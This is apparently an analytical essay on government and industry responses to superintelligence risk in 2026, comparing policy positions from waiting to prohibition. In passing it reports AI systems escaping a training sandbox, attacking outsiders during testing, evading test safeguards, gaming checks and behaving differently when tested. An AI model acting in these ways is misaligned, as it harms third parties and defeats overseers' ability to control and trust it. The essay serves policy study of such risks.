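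### The reasons for waiting in January 2026

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on whether advanced AI would stay controllable (Hansard, 2026). The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had recently warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Goldsmith wanted a prohibition until somebody knew how to control such a system, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power plants.

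Two years earlier, Baroness Harding had sat on the committee that called existential concerns exaggerated. She now spoke of "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control, and proposed an inquiry like Mary Warnock's on embryo research, as the Future of Humanity Institute had in 2016. Only Baroness Bennett expressed much scepticism about general AI, though she spoke mostly about power cuts and severed cables.

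The debate is weaker evidence of a change in parliamentary opinion than it looks. It lasted under an hour, and peers with no interest in the subject had little reason to attend. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns on superintelligence, for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. Several speakers had brought the same quotations, and Baroness Cass cut hers because other speakers had already used them.

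Lord Leong replied for the government. He did not call the danger science fiction, and he accepted that general AI might arrive by 2030. He still gave several reasons for not legislating:

- Experts disagreed considerably about when general AI or superintelligence would come.
- Without a shared scientific understanding, the government might either underreact or overcorrect "against innovation".
- AI has uses everywhere, so regulators should mostly control it at the point of use, under existing laws.
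- One bill would struggle to cover everything, and ministers needed more evidence about which level to regulate, such as the data, the model or the infrastructure.

The first two reasons are milder forms of the old ones about timing and speculation. Nobody had claimed that general AI was decades away, only that its arrival date was uncertain. That is a much worse reason to wait, because it could arrive early.

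The main defence of delay had become the argument that AI should be regulated at the point of use. This makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because an employment regulator knows more about hiring than an AI regulator would. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether it gave the developers of general systems a free pass, and Lord Leong answered that the government was still working out where to regulate. The objection is strong for loss of control, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, before there is any point of use to regulate. Six months after this exchange, Mythos 5 attacked strangers during a test conducted by the government's AI Security Institute.

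Lord Leong's figures also show the government's priorities, with up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable and about £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies.

### The UN speeches and the White House accord

The subject returned to the top of international politics in one week of September 2026. On the 21st, 22 leaders published a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They represented 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the European Commission. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They called for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and shared reports of serious incidents.

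Their most ambitious suggestion was that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a weak response, but the White House's 2016 milestones had no response attached to them. The leaders did not say what the thresholds should be, and the text is not binding. The United States, China and Britain had not signed it at launch.

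Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, summarised the rest of the week for the Future of Life Institute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards. In its headline, the institute described world leaders as calling to "rein in" a superintelligence race. That is a campaign group's interpretation, at least of the joint appeal, which does not contain the word "superintelligence".

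The term "superintelligence" got its most prominent official use a week later, on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the accord has little to do with superintelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The standards include protection against systems gaining access they were not meant to have, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI.

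The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as follows: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

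Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the standards they should check against are settled. Still, the Trump administration was now asking companies for outside audits, after mocking safety talk in Paris.

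More declarations followed in November. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that governments and companies met in Paris on the 9th and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. Two weeks later, the UN held a special summit in Barbados with "AI Safety" back in the title. The Finnish government's account, in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, emphasizes sharing AI's benefits as much as control.

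### Burnham's line in the sand

The most alarmed statement by any head of a major government came from Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister since the Lords debate. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls this a "dangerous tipping point". Burnham proposed four principles as the basis of a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would try to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

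- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Andy Burnham had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter it had sent him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the MPs present, records the passages he read aloud. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*,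 2026).

Burnham promised to pass a bill on cyber security for services such as hospitals, power and water, but he did not announce a law on frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which gave Britain a new reason for waiting. There is a real case for seeking agreement first, because the leading developers are mostly American and a British law alone would not stop them. But his advisers had told him that the decisive choices would fall in this period, and a non-binding compact sometime in 2027 is a slow response. When Byrne asked whether the laboratories would accept the principles, given how much of an evaluator's evidence Anthropic had recently redacted, Burnham could only describe encouraging conversations.

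| Measure | Legal force | Does it address superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Not by name; mentions problems of control and catastrophic harm |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, 2024–25 | Act binding, code voluntary | Not by name; the code makes companies assess loss of control |
| California SB 53, in force 2026 | Binding | Not by name; covers models that evade control |
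| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Binding | No; frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Not by name; suggests capability thresholds and verification |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | In its title only |
| Burnham's four principles, November 2026 | None | Nearly; aimed at AI that improves itself beyond human control |

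### Why official positions moved

Official concern rose in 2023, fell until early 2025 and rose again in 2026. More capable systems alone can't explain all three changes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 plainly helped start the first rise, but models kept improving through 2024 while governments shifted their attention to AI's opportunities. Expert warnings alone can't explain the changes either. Hawking and colleagues warned the public in 2014 with little effect on policy, and the signatories of the extinction statement were still speaking out in the period before the Paris summit, when official concern was falling.

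Rivalry between states explains the fall better. The Lords committee worried in 2024 that Britain could not keep pace with its competitors. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. At the summit, Vance talked about winning. Rivalry also helps explain why the measures of 2026 are mostly voluntary. Trump accepted promises from American companies but refused any international scheme that might bind them.

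Incidents are the best-supported explanation for the second rise. The 22 leaders cited break-ins by AI systems as a reason for their appeal, within weeks of companies disclosing them. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those attacks involved people misusing AI rather than losing control of it, but they made the whole subject feel urgent. However, incidents cannot explain the binding laws, because the EU code and SB 53 came before them. Those laws are largely a delayed result of the alarm in 2023. Legislatures take two or three years to turn alarm into law, and these ones continued their work after the alarm had faded.

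Burnham credited people who had told him privately what they were seeing. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and said that even the laboratories were becoming worried about the pace and the lack of guardrails. Politicians do not always know or admit why they change their minds, and a new prime minister may want a subject of his own. Yet the Lords had heard public versions of the same warnings in January, and the government had not changed its position. By November the warnings may have carried more weight because they came with evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and because the government's own scientists agreed.

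Public opinion is the hardest influence to assess. It appears in the official record mostly as a wish to reassure people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the signing of the accord that companies needed to build public confidence, which is also part of Burnham's fourth principle. Meanwhile, Trump was defending new data centres to communities that did not want them. Politicians had reasons to look careful about AI, but resentment of data centres is very different from fear of superintelligence, and these documents do not separate the two.

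These explanations leave out the effect of the AI Security Institute. Sunak had declined to legislate in 2023 but had hired people who could test models, and the institute had tested more than 30 by January 2026. When Burnham needed to know whether the laboratories' fears were reasonable, he could ask the institute's staff, who did not work for a laboratory, and he credited Sunak for this.

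## Whether to act now, and how far

The laws and accords of 2023 to 2026 mostly require companies to describe what they are doing. People who agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic still disagree about whether governments should go further. Some would focus on present harms, or on making society better able to withstand AI's effects. Others want governments to write strict rules now that take effect only when certain evidence appears, to slow the growth of AI's abilities, or to prohibit superintelligence.

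### Present harms first

Brookings argued in July 2025 that officials and researchers have limited money and should spend most of it on harms that AI already causes. It welcomed the Paris summit's turn away from existential risk. Under its proposal, governments would still support research on misalignment in present systems, partly because that research might give clues to the larger problem, and would address superintelligence when companies came closer to building it.

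This advice depended on having "plenty of time". Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That is no longer true. Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 recruited experts. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents handle much of that work.

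AI fraud has real victims, while the victims of superintelligence are hypothetical. A defender could rely on this instead of the claim about time. It is a good reason to spend money on fraud, but it doesn't show how much to spend on anything else. The position also needs to specify when superintelligence would become worth acting on, and Brookings didn't do so. It repeated a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng in 2015, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Anyone who still thinks so should say what developments in AI would change their mind.

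### Resilience and reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the technology more seriously. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it transforms society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They think many AI executives ignore this constraint, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely on slowing the growth of AI's abilities as the way to keep society safe.

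Kapoor and colleagues are also impatient with people who see only the limits and defend existing arrangements. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. In medicine, an enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether trials could be faster.

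They want governments to reform institutions and build resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they think society must be able to cope when alignment and access controls fail. A resilient hospital, for example, could treat patients for a week with its computer network down. They take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. Their first results were reassuring, because expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

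The case for resilience assumes that organisations change slowly. Its main difficulty is that, if they do, they will also install defences slowly, while AI laboratories move fast. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool is unlikely to rebuild its computer security in two. Slow adoption does keep AI out of many places where it could do damage, so this objection does not refute the case for resilience. But resilience works best when people can recover from the harm, and they might not be able to if an AI system suddenly seized power.

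### Rules that wait for a trigger

A government that is unsure whether the danger is real can still decide now what it will do if certain evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for strict requirements that would take effect automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if it didn't. This approach is attractive because people with very different forecasts can agree on it. Someone who is sure that AI will never automate its own research loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

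Companies already have rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it allows a generation's worth of model progress to happen in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that required safeguards from every company could remove that reason for adjusting them.

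Triggers are hard to set because the evidence is imprecise and the response takes time. For the model that surprised Cotra in March, the length of software task it could complete was plausibly anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If a law had set its trigger at 24 hours, the company and the regulator could both have claimed that the evidence supported them. Test results are even harder to interpret when models detect signs of being tested, because they may behave differently. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months and inspectors need a year to start work after the trigger is reached. By the time they start, AI can do tasks eight times as long. To have inspectors in place when AI can do 80-hour tasks, the law would have to set the trigger at ten hours, when the evidence of danger will be less convincing.

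Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of them law, are close to this position. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would not know in advance what evidence would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval before release would work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would come too late for a model that attacked outsiders during testing, as Claude Mythos 5 did. Regulation at the point of use has the same problem.

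### Pacing the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems, have both asked for limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in September and expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). In November he proposed that laboratories adopt common limits. A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits, changing over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

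They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and surrender human control. They also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. These views are compatible if the safeguards keep up, and the proposal is meant for the case in which they don't. In September, after an agent had escaped from an isolated training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would spread that burden across the industry.

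Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh but fair to the text so far. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested in the OpenAI post *Governance of superintelligence* that the world might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI's abilities, but three and a half years later there is still no cap.

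OpenAI did propose a measure, which is the hardest part to agree on. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that actually came at position $i$ in a text of length $N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and Pachocki published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5.

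On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he had three criticisms of loss as the basis for a limit:

- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems, and none of that changes the score.
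- **It is easy to game.** A company could, for example, leave certain material out of the first stage and teach it later.
- **It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.** If only the first stage has a limit, money will go to the second.

The last criticism is the most serious, because a limit on loss could move investment into reinforcement learning, the part of training most closely associated with misconduct. Anthropic's models learned in this stage to reason that a test wouldn't check what they had done. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements alongside loss, and a workable limit would need them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer than loss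 to what people fear, but a company would have more room for judgement in calculating them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation as well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would have the law require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit on AI development, to prevent full self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. States could still pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued. Mowshowitz supports much of this but distrusts the strategy behind it. Anthropic competes at the frontier to raise the industry's standards, but this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

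The closest proposal in Congress to this position is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer, most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated researcher.

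### Prohibition until superintelligence is safe

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon all signed it.

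The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposed broad regulation in 2016, now thinks that only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. It argues that if building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone, no safety test or insurance scheme makes it acceptable. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning. Miotti's appeal, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), was published two days after 22 leaders called for control of frontier AI, though the leaders asked for much less.

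In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The ban's critics have found a real problem, which Reason described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban on superintelligence alone is easy to defend but may be useless, because nobody knows which training run will produce it, and a company might lose control of the system before the company could prove that it had broken the law. A ban therefore has to cover earlier systems, but the further back it reaches, the greater the number of useful products it takes away. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds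 better AI. That avoids part of the problem, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so legislators would have to decide how much AI help in building a model would make that model illegal.

The condition for lifting a ban is also a problem. Scientists may never agree that a superintelligent system is safe, because they can't observe one without building it. Supporters can reply that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems, such as whether an alignment method keeps working as models grow, just as aircraft designers test wings before carrying passengers. Some supporters would presumably accept a ban that never ended, but anyone who signed the statement hoping for a short delay may not get one, because it has no time limit.

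### Whether rival states would stop

Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, a podcast from September 2026, takes its title from the most common objection to strong action. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the argument goes, the world gets the same dangerous systems a little later, under a worse government. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, discusses the fear that China will dominate the whole chain of AI technology. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the claim that China would keep racing if America slowed "complete BS".

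Neither can know, because the answer depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 10 to the country that has it and -10 to the other, and a catastrophe is worth -100 to each. If both slow down, each gets 0. The table uses invented figures to show what each would prefer at three levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
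|---|---|---|
| 5% / 9% | Race (5 beats 0) | Race (−9 beats −15) |
| 12% / 18% | Slow down (0 beats −2) | Race (−18 beats −22) |
| 20% / 35% | Slow down (0 beats −10) | Slow down (−30 beats −35) |

The objection is correct in the top row, where each country races whatever the other does, but wrong in the bottom row, where racing is so dangerous that neither country wants to race even to keep up. In the middle row, each country would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and would race if it didn't, so inspectors who could confirm that the other side had slowed would be enough to stop the race. A government that publicly dismisses the danger makes the top row more likely, because its rivals will assume that it means to race.

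A country that is ahead can also slow down alone for a while. With a six-month lead, it can spend up to six months on safety before a rival catches up. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills aimed at keeping advanced chips from China. Restricting chips could lengthen the lead, but it could also make an agreement harder, because Chinese officials might see a proposal for a joint slowdown as another attempt to hold them back. The objection is therefore strong against a long prohibition by one country, but weak against a short pause or negotiations.

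### Whether rules would entrench the leading companies

Large companies can more easily afford to comply with rules. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. The leading companies also help write the rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that even Altman, whose company might benefit, has warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands.

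Legislators can deal with much of the cost by exempting small developers, as New York did with its $500 million revenue threshold. The effect on competition also depends on the type of rule. A licence with high fixed costs protects the leading companies, but a limit on capability does the opposite, at least at first, because it stops the leader while its rivals can keep improving until they reach the same level. There is therefore reason to suspect that leading companies will prefer licences to limits. This makes OpenAI's support for limits somewhat to its credit, although a company that expected to fall behind would also have reason to ask everyone to stop.

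A pact among the companies might also violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A promise not to build better models looks a lot like such an agreement. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits for itself, which might avoid the problem. A law would avoid it more reliably and would also bind companies that hadn't volunteered.

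### Whether enforcement would be too intrusive

The most detailed plan for enforcing a prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, limited how much computing anyone could use to train a model, and banned some kinds of research. The coalition would monitor any cluster at least as powerful as about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a size that a university department could own.

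Supporters of strong action reply that enforcement is easier than it sounds, since advanced chips come from a handful of factories and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could watch a few dozen buildings and leave everyone else alone. This is a good answer for now, but better software weakens it every year. According to the figure Tadepalli used, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 annually. A forbidden system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in five years and ten in ten years. By then inspectors would have to look inside small offices. The treaty bans some research to slow these software improvements, but restricting what scientists may study is more intrusive than counting chips.

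AI also spreads quickly among states, companies and other groups, as FAS notes, which makes access harder to control than it was for nuclear weapons. A prohibition enforced through hardware would therefore delay development for years but not forever, and it would become harsher the longer it lasted.

Rules that apply only to the leading companies are much easier to enforce, but inspectors need to see inside those companies. Anthropic allowed the broad conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but removed most of the best evidence for them, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, since publishing methods for faster progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. A government inspector with the power to act wouldn't need to publish the evidence, though the public would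 have to trust the inspector.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The arrangement is promising but voluntary, and the company could end it just when the evaluators found something serious. The SAFE AI Act would take that choice away. Its powers would be intrusive for companies, but bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work inside the firms they oversee, and few people regard that as a threat to their freedom.

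### Too early or too late

Each position risks a different mistake.

| Position | Cost if the fears are unfounded | Danger if they are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | Almost none | Governments have no rules, inspectors or agreements ready |
| Resilience and reform | Some spending, most of it useful anyway | Defences fail against a system more capable than the defenders |
| Rules with a trigger | Testing, paperwork and some false alarms | The trigger comes too late, or a model hides its abilities |
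| Pacing | Slower growth and later medicines | The limits are too loose, or companies evade them |
| Prohibition | Everything superintelligence could have provided, for as long as the ban lasts | Somebody builds it in secret |

The harm from delay is easy to underrate because its victims are anonymous. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so, counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the threshold is 0.75 points.

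How hard that is depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 5 percent, the median estimate of surveyed AI researchers, a year's delay has to remove between 1.5 and 15 percent of the danger, which seems possible if researchers use the year well. If it is 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' estimate, the delay has to remove a fifth of the danger in the modest case. In the extreme case no delay could be worth it, because the required reduction is larger than the whole risk. At either figure, a year's delay achieves nothing if companies carry on as before and then release the same system. People who want to slow down should therefore say what they would do with the time. Altman and Brockman partly do, since their limits loosen only when safeguards improve.

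Failing to act in time is harder to correct than acting unnecessarily. Congress can repeal an unnecessary limit, or write one that expires after two years unless it votes to renew it, but it can't undo a loss of control over AI. This is a reason to adopt inexpensive, easily reversed measures even when the need for them is uncertain. It is a weaker argument for a worldwide prohibition, which would take years to negotiate and might be nearly as hard to end.

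### Measures the positions share

Alignment research has a place in all five positions, though Brookings wanted it mainly for present systems. At least four also have a use for independent testing and measurement. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether AI can do open-ended research, a trigger depends on having something to measure, pacing depends on knowing where the frontier is, and enforcing a prohibition requires a way to recognise what it prohibits. Reports of near misses would be useful under all five, whether the reader wants to repair a hospital's network or stop a training run.

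Resilience also has supporters outside the group that prioritizes it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) compares it with cybersecurity, where emergency teams, encryption and monitoring reduced the internet's dangers to a tolerable level. OpenAI thought an equivalent for AI would be essential whether AI turned out to be a normal technology or developed into superintelligence at unprecedented speed.

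There is less agreement on who should be in charge. In the same document, OpenAI argued that AI at around its 2025 level should face few new rules, and certainly not fifty different sets of state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The binding American rules on catastrophic risk have so far come from states, so a federal law that overrode them could leave companies with weaker obligations than they have now.
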